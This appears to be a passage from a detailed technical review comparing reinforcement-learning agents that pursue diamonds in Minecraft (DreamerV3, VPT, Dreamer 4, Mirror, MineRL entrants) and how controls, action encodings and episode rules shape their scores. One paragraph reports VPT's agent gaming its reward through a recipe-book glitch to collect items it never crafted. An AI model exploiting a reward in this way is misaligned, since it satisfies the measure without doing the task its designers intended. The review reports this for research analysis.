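In the 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues listed the faster block breaking as a limitation and suggested that techniques from earlier research could remove the need for it. They also acknowledged that DreamerV3 collects diamonds only occasionally, whereas human experts can typically collect them in any world. The 2024 and 2025 versions don't discuss these limitations in their conclusions, but both mention the block-breaking setting and the reason for it in the main text. The project's web page doesn't mention the setting.

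Some readers thought the change simplified the task. A LessWrong post about the preprint, *linkpost dreamerv3 a general rl architecture*, describes the task in passing as "a simplified version of Minecraft". That description is right, but how much the simplification matters depends on which claim one is assessing.

Faster block breaking does little to weaken the claim that DreamerV3 can learn a long chain of subgoals from sparse rewards. Breaking a log takes no skill beyond learning to hold the button, and the agent still had to work out that logs lead to planks and eventually to an iron pickaxe. The three baselines also show that the rest of the task remained hard. But the objection is strong against the claim that DreamerV3 learned to get diamonds in *Minecraft* as people play it, because the published runs don't show that it could have got even a log at normal breaking speed.

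The stated justification also explains only why the agent needed help holding the button, not why it should be able to tunnel several times faster. The extra speed affects comparisons with people. Hafner and colleagues mention that experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond, which seems close to DreamerV3's limit of 30 minutes. Those players were digging at ordinary speed, and would presumably need less time with fast-breaking blocks.

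The claim that DreamerV3 works "out of the box" is similarly ambiguous, because an algorithm can handle new kinds of problems without retuning and still depend heavily on its interface. Hafner and colleagues call the need for such retuning "brittleness", and DreamerV3 did well by that standard, since it played Minecraft with the same settings it used for Atari games and simulated robots. But the researchers did adapt the environment to the agent. They tested the environment by playing it themselves, fixed the problems they found, and chose a break speed that suited a policy that samples its actions.

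### The same setting in MineDojo

MineDojo also has a break-speed multiplier, so it would be convenient for testing this dependence. According to MineDojo's programming reference, the default of 1.0 is ordinary speed, and larger values make blocks break faster. A researcher could train agents at 1, 10 and 100 while keeping everything else the same.

However, the documentation's example of this setting is confusing. According to MineDojo's *Task Customization*, an agent with bare hands has to attack "four or five times" to get a log at ordinary speed, but only once when blocks break ten times faster. If each attack were one action lasting one tick, both numbers would be far too low, because the log takes 60 ticks to break at ordinary speed and 6 at ten times that speed.

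The attack counts make sense if an attack means a longer press of the button. Four or five attacks add up to 60 ticks if each lasts 12 to 15 ticks, or a little over half a second. At ten times the speed, the block needs only 6 ticks, which fit within a single press. This interpretation is a guess, since MineDojo doesn't define an attack and calls the description qualitative. The description also can't be literally true of separate presses, because the block would recover each time the agent let go.

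The choice of multiplier strongly affects how likely an agent is to break a block by chance. An agent that picks evenly among 25 actions would need about 10 million steps to make five attacks in a row, which is within DreamerV3's training budget, but sixty in a row would take far too many steps to be feasible. At ten times the ordinary speed, the log in MineDojo's example breaks after one attack, but a policy that acts on every tick would still have to choose attack six times in a row.

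## Agents that use a human player's mouse and keyboard

VPT played without the help DreamerV3 had in breaking blocks and making tools. Blocks took their ordinary time to break, the policy chose an action on every tick, and crafting meant dragging items around a menu. Baker and colleagues knew that these controls would make exploration much harder, but chose them largely because people play Minecraft this way and have put huge amounts of video online. An agent with the same controls can copy those players directly. No player in the videos crafts a pickaxe with a single action, so an agent that crafts that way can't copy them directly.

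### Learning to play from video

Online videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, and imitation learning needs both. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen and their key and mouse input. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the player's action at each frame of a video. Its input is 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and includes frames from after the action, which makes the task much easier than playing. For example, if the view swings left from one frame to the next, the model can infer that the player moved the mouse left without having to work out why. On recordings not used in training, it predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of contractor play would have been nearly as useful.

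They then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video, cut it down to 70,000 hours of clean footage, and used the model to label every frame with an action. On these labels they trained a policy, which they call the foundation model, to predict the player's next action from the current and earlier frames only. Trained only to imitate players, it learned to chop down trees but rarely got much further. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, against 5.44 for the contractors. Further imitation training, on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new worlds, produced an "early-game model" that made 2.5 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model.

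The last step was reinforcement learning. The agent received rewards for obtaining the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, including repeated rewards for items it needs in bulk, such as a reward for each log up to eight. It played about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 233,000 hours of game time.

During this step, Baker and colleagues penalised the agent for moving its action probabilities away from those of the policy it started from, and relaxed the penalty as training went on. The penalty replaced the usual bonus for randomness. An agent that hasn't yet found the next reward therefore explores by acting like a person, and people hold the attack button down until the block breaks. Without the penalty, the agent learned to get only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, which the early-game model could already get. Baker and colleagues think it forgot its later skills before they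 could earn it any reward.

### What the policy chooses 20 times a second

On each tick, VPT's policy chooses which of 20 keys and buttons to press and how far to move the mouse. The mouse movement has 11 possible values horizontally and 11 vertically. These are close together for small movements and far apart for large ones, so the agent can both place a cursor precisely in a menu slot and turn its view quickly. In early experiments, this uneven spacing improved crafting.

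Twenty on-off keys and 121 mouse movements give about 127 million combinations, too many for a network to list. Baker and colleagues ruled out pointless ones, such as pressing forward and back together, and then split the rest into two choices. The first sets the keys and decides whether the mouse moves at all. If it does, the second picks one of the 121 movements. The first choice has 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 options. (The paper prints 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped.)

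They had started with a simpler, factored encoding, in which the policy sets each key independently. Suppose that, in some situation, half of all players walk forward while attacking, and the other half step left while dropping an item. A factored policy can learn only that each of the four keys is down half the time. If it draws them independently, it produces one of the two real combinations one time in 8, and it presses nothing, which no player did, one time in 16.

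Baker and colleagues trained imitation policies with both encodings. The two policies collected and crafted items at fairly similar rates, but the factored policy did nothing far more often, even though its training data contained no idle frames. The game accepts the same keys in either case, so this test changed only how the policy represents its actions, not the interface.

People press nothing on 35% of ticks, but early versions of the policy pressed nothing far more often, in many cases on more than 95% of ticks. Baker and colleagues compared policies trained on all the frames with policies trained after removing every idle frame, only runs of three or more idle frames, or only runs of 21 or more. Policies generally crafted more when idle frames were removed, and removing runs of three or more worked slightly better than the alternatives. The researchers found this after training their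 largest models and lacked the resources to retrain them.

### Crafting through a menu

A proficient player takes a median of 50 seconds, or about 970 actions, to make a crafting table in a new world. The player first reaches a tree and breaks a log. They then open the inventory, pick up the log, put it in the crafting grid, take out the planks, put one in each of the four cells and take out the table. The crafting takes eight clicks, with a cursor movement before each one. An agent with abstract crafting actions needs two actions to do the same crafting. Wooden tools take a proficient player about 1,390 actions from the start, stone tools about 2,790, and a diamond pickaxe more than 24,000.

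The agent also has to be able to read the menus. Baker and colleagues shrank the game's picture to 128 by 128 pixels, the smallest size at which they found the menus legible. Aiming the cursor can be hard even when a program has the recipe. In *StructAgent* (2026), a language-model agent leaves crafting to a script that calculates cursor movements without checking the screen. Small errors add up until the clicks miss the menu cells, and the agent can use up the rest of its budget retrying one recipe.

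Menus also let VPT's agent earn reward for items it hadn't crafted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes a glitch in the recipe book, a menu that fills in the crafting grid when the player clicks on an item. If the player closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item appears in the inventory although the player never made it. The item is useless, but VPT's reward function counted it. An agent that earned its crafting-table reward this way had no table to place, so it couldn't make a pickaxe. The glitch depends on closing a menu at the right moment, so an agent that crafted with a single action couldn't have triggered it.

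According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers suspected that this was the main reason reinforcement learning from the foundation model failed to learn even the steps before making a pickaxe. In the original VPT paper, however, the agent trained from the foundation model mined iron ore, which requires a working stone pickaxe, and got stuck at smelting. Baker and colleagues attributed this to the foundation model hardly ever smelting iron. Jeff Clune is an author of both papers, so the two accounts may refer to different runs. In both accounts, training from the early-game model went better, and Dharna and colleagues add that the glitch didn't take hold there.

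### How far VPT got

| Start of reinforcement learning | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|
| Random network | almost nothing; a few sticks |
| Foundation model | everything up to iron ore and a furnace |
| Early-game model, no penalty | logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game model | iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamond in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

The 2.5% is the rate at which VPT made a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, not the rate at which it found diamonds. Contractors trying to make the same pickaxe got an iron pickaxe in 57% of episodes, a diamond in 15% and a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The agent found diamonds about as often as the contractors but made diamond pickaxes only a fifth as often. Each of the agent's figures comes from one training run.

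The run from a random network is the closest published counterpart to the missing DreamerV3 run at ordinary speed. It never collected logs reliably. By the earlier calculation, an agent that randomly presses attack on half its ticks would need more than 100 million times the length of VPT's reinforcement learning to break a log. The few sticks the run collected came from breaking leaves, which have a hardness of only 0.2. A bare hand breaks leaves in 6 ticks, and the same random agent would need about 126. The run fits these figures well, since its agent could reliably break only blocks that need a short hold.

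VPT's failed run shows only that one algorithm made no progress without human data under these controls. Hafner and colleagues go further when they present DreamerV3 as collecting diamonds without the human data that VPT "required". Baker and colleagues didn't train the same algorithm from scratch with simpler controls, so the failed run doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the interface.

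Agents with harder controls don't always score lower. Baker and colleagues cite two earlier agents with simplified actions that each got diamonds in about 0.1% of 15-minute episodes. VPT got them nearly 200 times as often, in less time and with the full set of controls. Its training on human video and the length of its training evidently more than made up for the harder interface.

### Dreamer 4 and Mirror

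Two later agents use nearly the same controls as VPT but learn in different ways. Dreamer 4, the agent from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trains a world model on recordings of human play to predict the game's next frames, given the player's actions. The network then learns to copy the recorded actions for each of a set of tasks and to predict the rewards. Finally, the policy trains inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings, with a penalty for departing from the copied behaviour. Dreamer 4 controls 23 on-off keys, chooses one of 121 mouse movements, and crafts through the game's menus.

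Dreamer 4 depends on people for its knowledge of how the game responds, its first policy and the situations in which it practises. Its developers report that it needed 100 times less data than VPT's imitation-only agent. They seem to be comparing Dreamer 4's 2,500 hours of video with the 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues collected for VPT. Baker and colleagues trained on only 70,000 of those hours, which is 28 times as much as Dreamer 4 used.

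*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Mirror, an agent that learns from videos of human play without data on which keys the players pressed. Mirror has two networks. The first, a video planner, takes the last few seconds of the game and generates video of the next 1.6 seconds as a human player might continue. The second predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. The agent carries out the predicted actions, but at first the resulting frames usually differ from the planned ones. The second network then trains on the actions taken and the frames that followed, while the planner generates a new plan from wherever the agent has ended up.

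The second network does the same job as VPT's inverse dynamics model but learns from the agent's own key presses instead of the contractors'. Ryu and colleagues sometimes add random actions so that the agent keeps discovering new effects. They make this randomness change slowly because people tend to repeat an action for several ticks. A button pressed at random tends to stay down for a while, which helps with breaking blocks. The planner also keeps proposing to break a block until it breaks.

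After 140 hours of play, or about 10 million ticks, Mirror obtained a log in 99.2% of test episodes. Blocks broke at ordinary speed, and Mirror chose an action on every tick, with no recorded key presses to copy. An agent can therefore learn to hold the button without faster breaking or recorded actions. But Mirror had a video planner already trained on thousands of examples of people doing this, so it wasn't exploring without guidance, as VPT's randomly initialized network was.

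Mirror uses no rewards, but it still takes a good deal from people:

- The planner learned from 2,946 hours of video of VPT's contractors.
- Ryu and colleagues used the contractors' logs to mark when players completed each of 16 subgoals, and trained the planner on clips with matching captions.
- During play, a hand-written program reads the agent's inventory and health, checks whether a menu is open, and gives the planner the next subgoal.
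- In training, the agent had time limits for reaching four milestones, and it sometimes restarted from a saved game in which it already had a stone pickaxe.

Ryu and colleagues also changed the video that the planner receives. Compression blurred the mouse cursor until it nearly vanished, so they drew one twice as large with a bright outline. Compression also made some item counts look like different numbers, so they enlarged the row of held items at the bottom of the screen threefold. Mirror uses the same controls as a human player, but the menus in its video are easier to read.

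They also tested a supervised version, whose second network learned from about 3,000 hours of recorded key presses without practising in the game. The table compares it with the other agents. The Dreamer 4 figures are the ones Ryu and colleagues report.

| Agent | Human play | Agent's own play | Test episode | Episodes with a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, all steps | 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with keys | 233,000 hours | 10 minutes | almost 20% |
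| Dreamer 4 | 2,500 hours with keys | none | 60 minutes | 0.7% |
| Mirror, supervised | about 3,000 hours with keys | none | 60 minutes | 5.5% |
| Mirror, self-improving | 2,946 hours of video | 140 hours | 60 minutes | none |

All four agents respawn after dying, returning to life near their starting point without their items. Their controls are almost the same, but their diamond rates range from zero to almost 20%, so most of that difference must come from how they learned.

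Ryu and colleagues describe finding a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes as a new record for agents that learn without playing the game. VPT's full agent did far better, finding one in 20% of ten-minute episodes. If it had an independent 20% chance in every ten minutes, it would find a diamond in about 74% of hour-long episodes. The true figure could be quite different, since the agent trained only on ten-minute episodes.

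The 5.5% figure is also rather uncertain, since it comes from seven of 128 episodes and is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 11%.

### Mirror under DreamerV3's episode rules

To compare Mirror with DreamerV3, Ryu and colleagues applied DreamerV3's episode rules to the self-improving agent's 128 test episodes, cutting each one off at 30 minutes or at the first death, whichever came sooner. In 48 of the episodes, the agent died before 30 minutes.

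Mirror's rate fell from 15.6% to 8.6% for the iron pickaxe (from 20 episodes to 11) and from 72.7% to 53.1% for the stone pickaxe. These were the same recordings of the same agent, so the episode rules alone had nearly doubled its iron pickaxe score. More time gives the agent more chances to find iron. Respawning lets it start again after dying, and anything it had already obtained still counts.

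Ryu and colleagues compared the new scores with DreamerV3's after about 10 million steps, which they read off a chart in the *Nature* paper.

| Milestone | DreamerV3 | Mirror, self-improving |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Planks | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Crafting table | 91.3% | 99.2% |
| Stick | 94.6% | 99.2% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 76.9% | 94.5% |
| Cobblestone | 67.4% | 57.0% |
| Stone pickaxe | 39.5% | 53.1% |
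| Furnace | 51.7% | 53.1% |
| Iron ore | 12.7% | 22.7% |
| Iron ingot | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Iron pickaxe | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% |

Mirror made an iron pickaxe five times as often. It succeeded in 11 of 128 episodes, so its true rate is probably between 5% and 15%. Luck in the test episodes is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but another training run might have given a different result.

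We can conclude much less from the two zeros for diamonds. DreamerV3 was only a tenth of the way through its training, and none of the 2023 runs had found a diamond that early. Even a fully trained DreamerV3, which finds diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, would have a 60% chance of finding none in 128 episodes. Mirror could be just as good at finding them and still have scored zero.

The new scores come from testing both agents under the same rules, but the agents had trained under different rules. DreamerV3 had one life per training episode, while Mirror's agent could die twice and continue. Mirror's agent might have played differently if it had trained with only one life.

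### Why the gap isn't a measure of the interface

Mirror did better on most milestones even though it had the harder controls. But the agents differed in many other ways, some of which favoured Mirror, so this result is only weak evidence that the controls matter little.

| | DreamerV3 | Mirror, self-improving | Easier for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human video | none | 2,946 hours | Mirror |
| Reward | 1 point per milestone | none | DreamerV3 |
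| Next goal | agent must work it out | a program supplies it | Mirror |
| Crafting and smelting | one action each | mouse and menus | DreamerV3 |
| Time to break a block | ordinary time divided by 100 | ordinary | DreamerV3 |
| Episode length | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | Mirror, until the rescoring |
| Death | ends the episode | agent respawns | Mirror, until the rescoring |

The rescoring removes only the last two differences from the test. Mirror's count of 10 million steps also excludes the 2,946 hours of human video its planner had already been trained on. At 20 frames a second, that is about 212 million frames, or 21 times as many as the agent saw in its own play. DreamerV3 started with no prior data. Mirror's lead could mean that human video helps more than fast-breaking blocks and one-step crafting combined, but it doesn't show how much either agent would gain or lose with the other's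 controls.

Success rates at individual milestones don't follow the difficulty of the controls either. Of the episodes in which DreamerV3 made a wooden pickaxe, about 88% went on to collect cobblestone, compared with 60% for Mirror. We would expect faster block breaking to help at this step. But Mirror's program also makes the agent collect spare wood before it goes underground, which takes time, and Ryu and colleagues list cobblestone among the subgoals where the agent most often got stuck.

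The order reverses at the next step, making a stone pickaxe from cobblestone. Mirror succeeded in 93% of cases and DreamerV3 in 59%, even though Mirror had to drag each item into place and DreamerV3 needed only one action once it was near a crafting table. DreamerV3 was still learning that a stone pickaxe was worth making and that it needed a table nearby, while Mirror's program specified the pickaxe by name and had the agent place a table first. At this point in training, choosing the right next step seems to have mattered more than the number of clicks it took.

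Another experiment by Ryu and colleagues comes closer to separating the controls from the planning. They replaced the video planner with VPT's trained agent, which played ahead in a copy of the game. Mirror's second network started from scratch and saw the resulting frames, but not the keys that VPT's agent had pressed. After about 80 hours of its own play, Mirror obtained its first diamonds, with ordinary block breaking and the game's own menus. So Mirror could learn the controls well enough to mine a diamond when it was given good enough plans. However, VPT's agent had needed human video and 233,000 hours of rewarded play to learn to make those plans.

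## Competitions that hid the meaning of the actions

VPT and Mirror both learned a great deal from human play. The MineRL competitions also gave entrants human play, about 60 million recorded frames, but from 2020 the organisers hid what the recorded actions meant. Entrants could see the player's screen before and after each action, but had no label identifying the action, such as pressing attack or crafting a pickaxe.

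### Hand-picked actions in 2019

In the first competition, entrants could read every action by name. They could also choose by hand which actions their agent used, as long as the choice didn't depend on what was happening in the game (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The top nine teams all reduced the action space (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*). One way was to remove actions that human experts almost never took. The team CraftRL joined basic actions into longer ones, and Elytra let the camera turn along only one axis.

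This kind of trimming is common in other games too, mostly guided by researchers' intuition, as Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020) note in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The organisers disliked it because they wanted learning methods that would also work outside Minecraft, for example on robots, where a list of useful Minecraft actions is no help. They had tried to discourage it by retraining the finalists' agents with altered actions and new textures (the images on the surfaces of blocks), but the actions still had meaningful names. A committee also had to read the entrants' code to find forbidden hand-written rules, which took longer than expected.

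For 2020, the organisers banned entrants from specifying actions by hand and replaced the actions with a code that made doing so very difficult.

### A code of 64 numbers

The code came from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into the input. The organisers trained one autoencoder for actions and another for everything the agent observes except the image, mainly its inventory. Both used lists of 64 numbers, each between about −1 and 1.

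At each step, the environment encodes the inventory as a list and gives it to the agent with the ordinary 64 by 64 pixel image. The agent returns its own list, which the decoder turns into buttons, camera angles and crafting choices for the game to apply. The organisers passed the recordings of human play through the same encoders, so players' and agents' actions use the same code.

Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, give the loss that the networks learned to minimise. Write *g* for the encoder, *f* for the decoder, *x* for an action and *z* for a random list of 64 numbers in the allowed range. The loss is the average of

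*d*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *x*) + *H*(*g*(*x*)) + *H*′(*f*(*z*)).

The first term measures how much an action changes when it is encoded and then decoded. *H* is zero if all 64 numbers are in range and otherwise grows with the excess, so an entry of 1.3 adds 0.3. *H*′ does the same for decoded actions that the game doesn't allow. A low loss means that every action has a code and that nearly every code stands for a valid action. The organisers trained the networks to an error of at most 10⁻¹², so the agent could still do everything it could before.

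The competitions left the image unchanged, so an entrant could still watch a recording and see a tree fall. Guss and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but they also wanted entrants to work on learning from pixels. The rules forbade any attempt to bypass the encoding.

In the final round, the organisers changed the code for the actions and the textures, and in 2020 they also changed some of the game's dynamics. Finalists submitted only their training program, which the organisers ran from scratch. According to the 2021 *challenge rules* from AIcrowd, which hosted the competitions, the recordings of human play changed to match. A program could therefore still work out useful actions from the recordings, but it would have failed if it relied on a stored copy of the old code for "attack".

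### Clustering what people did

Few learning algorithms work well with an action made of 64 continuous numbers. The 2020 team NoActionWasted tried to train on the vectors directly and failed. Another team, HelloWorld, got unsatisfactory results with DDPG, an established algorithm for continuous actions. At least four of the top nine teams that year, and all of the organisers' baselines, instead used K-means clustering to reduce the vectors to a short list of actions.

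K-means places a chosen number of centres among the vectors to minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. It alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. MineRL's tutorial *K-means exploration* groups 100,000 actions from players chopping trees into 32 clusters. Its agent repeatedly picks a centre at random and sends it to the environment for four ticks.

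A learning agent instead chooses actions with its policy. AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021* notebook, the sample code for the 2021 Research track, groups human actions into 100 clusters and replaces each action with the number of its nearest cluster centre. A network then learns to predict that number from the image. During play, the program samples a number from the network's probabilities and sends the matching centre as the action.

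The result is a flat action space, like DreamerV3's list of 25 actions, except that an algorithm compiled it from human play. Guss and colleagues write that hiding the actions "completely prevented" teams from shaping them. It did prevent shaping by hand, but the entrants still ended up with a short list of actions that people find useful.

### How a crafting action disappears

The list can leave out something essential. Suppose the code had two numbers instead of 64, and the recordings held these 1,000 actions.

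| Action | Code | Times in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | (0.8, 0) | 600 |
| Turn slightly left | (−0.6, 0.5) | 200 |
| Turn far left | (−0.6, 0.8) | 197 |
| Craft planks | (0.2, −0.8) | 2 |
| Craft a crafting table | (0.5, −0.8) | 1 |

With five clusters, each action has its own centre, so no action is lost. With four, the two crafting actions share a centre at their average, (0.3, −0.8). The decoder turns this centre into the action with the nearest code, perhaps "craft planks". The result is the same every time, so the agent can't make both planks and a table, and it needs both to get a wooden pickaxe.

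With three clusters, the best grouping combines both crafting actions with attack and keeps the two left turns separate. Merging the turns would add about 8.9 to the total squared distance because players make them so often, while merging three crafting actions with 600 attacks adds only about 2.7. The shared centre is (0.798, −0.004), which is almost identical to the code for attack, so no policy that picks from these three centres can craft anything.

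K-means weights each action by how often people take it, but the most important actions in this task are rare. For example, a player needs to craft a wooden pickaxe only once in an episode of up to 18,000 steps. NoActionWasted used 150 clusters because using fewer lost some rare but important actions. Clustering can also lose movements. Another entrant, karolisram (2021), reported in the forum post *Obfuscated actions + KMeans analysis* that agents sometimes had no action for looking up.

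Teams found several remedies besides adding clusters. MajiManji kept a separate list of actions that were rare overall but occurred in most episodes, and had its agent occasionally try one at random. NoActionWasted also addressed the problem of holding a button by training its network to predict how many ticks to repeat each action. The winners of 2020 and 2021 ran the clustering separately for different parts of the task.

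### SEIHAI and JueWu-MC

HelloWorld's agent, SEIHAI, won in 2020. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes five smaller agents that take turns: one chops trees, one crafts a wooden pickaxe, one digs stone, one crafts stone tools, and one searches for iron. A sixth network, the scheduler, learned from the recordings which agent should act in each situation.

Mao and colleagues kept the crafting actions by separating actions that changed the inventory from those that didn't. This was possible because, even when encoded, an inventory change alters the 64 numbers. For chopping, digging and searching, they divided each group into 30 clusters. For the two crafting agents, they discarded every action that left the inventory unchanged and clustered the rest, so walking and turning could no longer crowd out crafting.

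SEIHAI's agent for stone tools picks at random from a small set of crafting actions. It made both the stone pickaxe and the furnace in 85% of the episodes in which SEIHAI had cobblestone. Crafting was therefore fairly easy with encoded actions once the right ones were on the list. Similarly, an agent that picks at random from DreamerV3's action list soon makes planks.

JueWu-MC, by the team X3, won the Research track in 2021. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, split the task into seven stages, and a controller chooses the stage from the coded inventory. They used K-means separately at each stage, with 64 clusters for chopping trees, 5 for making the wooden pickaxe, 10 for digging stone and 3 for stone tools. The agent has three other main parts:

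- For each action, a network learns which part of the image the action tends to change. For attack, this turned out to be the object in front of the agent, so the network learned something of what the action does without its name.
- For wooden tools, Lin and colleagues kept only recordings in which the player crafted things in the most common order. They trained ten policies on different subsets and let them vote on each action.
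- When searching for iron ore, the agent gets extra reward for situations that resemble its own earlier successes and loses reward for those that resemble its failures.

Removing any of these lowered the score. The first two mattered more than the third, which helps only late in the task.

The table shows how often each agent reached a milestone. SEIHAI's figures come from the official evaluation, while JueWu-MC's come from multiplying the success rates that Lin and colleagues give for its stages.

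| Milestone | SEIHAI | JueWu-MC |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 64% | 92% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 46% | 88% |
| Cobblestone | 36% | 85% |
| Furnace | 31% | 74% |
| Iron ore | 7% | 34% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 4% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% |

The comparison probably overstates JueWu-MC's performance. Its rates imply an average of about 114 points, which is consistent with its developers' own runs (over 100 points) but above its official score of 76.97. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to a software update, since they had used MineRL 0.3.7 and the organisers' platform used 0.4.2, but they did not test this explanation. The new code in the final is unlikely to be the whole cause, because X3 had scored only 68.12 on the same platform in the first round, before the code changed.

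SEIHAI failed most often at the start, before any crafting. In 72 of 200 episodes it never got a log, which Mao and colleagues attributed to starting places such as deserts, cliffs and water.

### Three years of scores

The team cit-ec.de originally came first in 2020 with 72.51 points, but the organisers later disqualified it for breaking the rules (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*), and the table leaves it out. All the scores are from the final round, where the maximum is 1,571.

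| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021, Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | readable | hidden | hidden |
| Winner | CDS | HelloWorld (SEIHAI) | X3 (JueWu-MC) |
| First place | 61.61 | 39.55 | 76.97 |
| Second place | 42.41 | 13.29 | 22.97 |
| Third place | 40.80 | 12.79 | 14.35 |
| Furthest item | iron ingot | iron ore | iron pickaxe, in X3's own tests |
| Training time | 6 days | 4 days | 4 days |
| Test episodes | 100 | 200 | 100 |

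(For 2019, Milani and colleagues name the furthest item only as the "penultimate prerequisite" for a diamond. Taken literally, that is an iron ingot.)

Scores fell when the organisers hid the meaning of the actions. The top nine teams averaged 25.84 points in 2019 and 16.42 in 2020. Almost half of the 2020 average came from cit-ec.de, which was disqualified. Only seven teams scored above zero, so without cit-ec.de a team with zero points enters the top nine and the average drops to about 8.4.

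It's tempting to read this drop as the cost of the code, but this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and much else changed:

- The ban on hand-picked actions began in the same year as the code, and the organisers also hid the inventory.
- Training time in the final fell from six days to four, and the hardware changed.
- Different people entered. There were 47 teams in 2019, 95 in 2020 and 59 in 2021, and the organisers suspect that the pandemic reduced the number of submissions in 2020.
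- Later teams could build on earlier ones. WinOrGoHome came second in 2021 by improving NoActionWasted's agent from the year before, which raised its score from 12.79 to 22.97.

The 2021 scores are another reason for caution. With the actions still hidden, JueWu-MC scored 15 points more than the 2019 winner and 37 more than SEIHAI, the 2020 winner. The 37-point gap between two winners under similar rules is larger than the 22-point drop from 2019 to 2020. However, the second- and third-place scores stayed far below their 2019 levels, so one strong team may account for most of the apparent recovery.

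### Two tracks in 2021

In 2021 the organisers added an Intro track with readable actions, mainly to attract newcomers. It had the same task, rewards and 15-minute episodes as the Research track. Comparing the two tracks avoids comparing different years, but their rules still differed in many ways.

| | Intro track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and inventory | readable | hidden |
| Hand-written behaviour | allowed | forbidden |
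| Hand-designed rewards | allowed | forbidden, though a bonus for novelty was allowed |
| Hand-written image processing | allowed | forbidden, apart from stacking frames |
| Steps in the game for training | unlimited | 8 million |
| Hardware | any | one K80 GPU for four days |
| Entry | trained agent | trained agent at first, then only the training program |
| New code and textures in the final | no | yes |

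WinOrGoHome won the Intro track with 645.55 points, more than eight times JueWu-MC's score. Its agent obtained the first diamonds in any MineRL competition, one in each of 21 of its 100 episodes. Those diamonds contributed about 215 points, and without them the agent would still have scored more than five times as much as JueWu-MC.

Kanervisto and colleagues report that the WinOrGoHome team designed 20 actions by hand, blocked some of them when they would be useless, and added its own rewards to guide the agent from item to item. The team trained the agent with PPO, which never found a diamond in Hafner and colleagues' comparison, for 2.5 billion frames. This is about 35,000 hours of play and more than 300 times the Research track's limit. Either the hand-designed parts or the extra training could explain most of the difference between the tracks.

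This result is also relevant to whether DreamerV3 needed faster block breaking. The Intro rules forbade changing the environment, so WinOrGoHome's agent presumably dug at ordinary speed, yet it found diamonds in about the same share of episodes as VPT later did. But it had five more minutes per episode than VPT and could craft with single actions. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a good diamond-finding agent without faster breaking if its designers help the agent enough in other ways.

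X3 came second in the Intro track with 442.38 points. It programmed nearly everything by hand and used a learned policy only for chopping trees. One of its combined actions holds the attack button until the inventory changes or a time limit runs out. The track's sample code, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2021* notebook for beginners, keeps attack pressed the whole time its network controls the search for wood. A script then crafts a wooden pickaxe and digs down. This agent averages 8.6 points. The best of the four baselines that the organisers supplied in 2020, when the actions were hidden, scored 2.94.

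Six teams appear in the organisers' top ten for both the Intro track and the first round of the Research track.

| Team | Intro | Research, first round |
|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | 10.55 |
| X3 | 442.38 | 68.12 |
| zhongguodui | 349.97 | 11.08 |
| MCAgent | 323.82 | 17.70 |
| xianyu | 79.06 | 16.71 |
| PA-P | 69.50 | 54.94 |

All six teams scored lower in the Research track, by factors ranging from 1.3 for PA-P to 61 for WinOrGoHome. This wide range suggests that the code did not impose a fixed penalty. The teams that lost most may have been those that made most use of the Intro track's freedom. WinOrGoHome, at least, entered quite different agents in the two tracks, and its Research agent learned only by imitation.

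Kanervisto and colleagues give three reasons why diamonds were out of reach in the Research track: important events are rare, 8 million steps amount to only about 450 full episodes, and Minecraft runs too slowly for much experimentation. The rarity of important events is the reason most closely related to hiding the actions. An Intro entrant can make the agent craft a pickaxe with a single if-then statement, whereas a Research agent must learn to do so from an event that happens once per episode. In the organisers' results, success drops sharply at the wooden pickaxe for the Research agents but not for the Intro winner. Yet JueWu-MC lost only about 4% of its episodes at that step in its developers' tests, so a method that isolates the crafting actions can avoid most of this loss.

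### Whose knowledge the code removed

An untrained network starts with random weights, so it has to learn what each action does whether or not the action is called "attack". The name helps the people who design the agent, because it lets them drop useless actions, script the crafting and hold the attack button down. By hiding the meaning of the actions, the competitions gave a very rough measure of how much this human knowledge helps.

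The code also made learning harder by turning buttons and menus into continuous numbers. Clustering undid much of this, though imperfectly. Entrants could still use much of what they knew about the game. They knew that wood comes before stone, and SEIHAI's five agents follow that order. The rewards weren't coded, so WinOrGoHome could feed the current reward into its Research agent to help identify the stage it had reached. Guss and colleagues accept that knowledge of Minecraft shaped the entries, and suggest that a future competition could also train each program on a different game.

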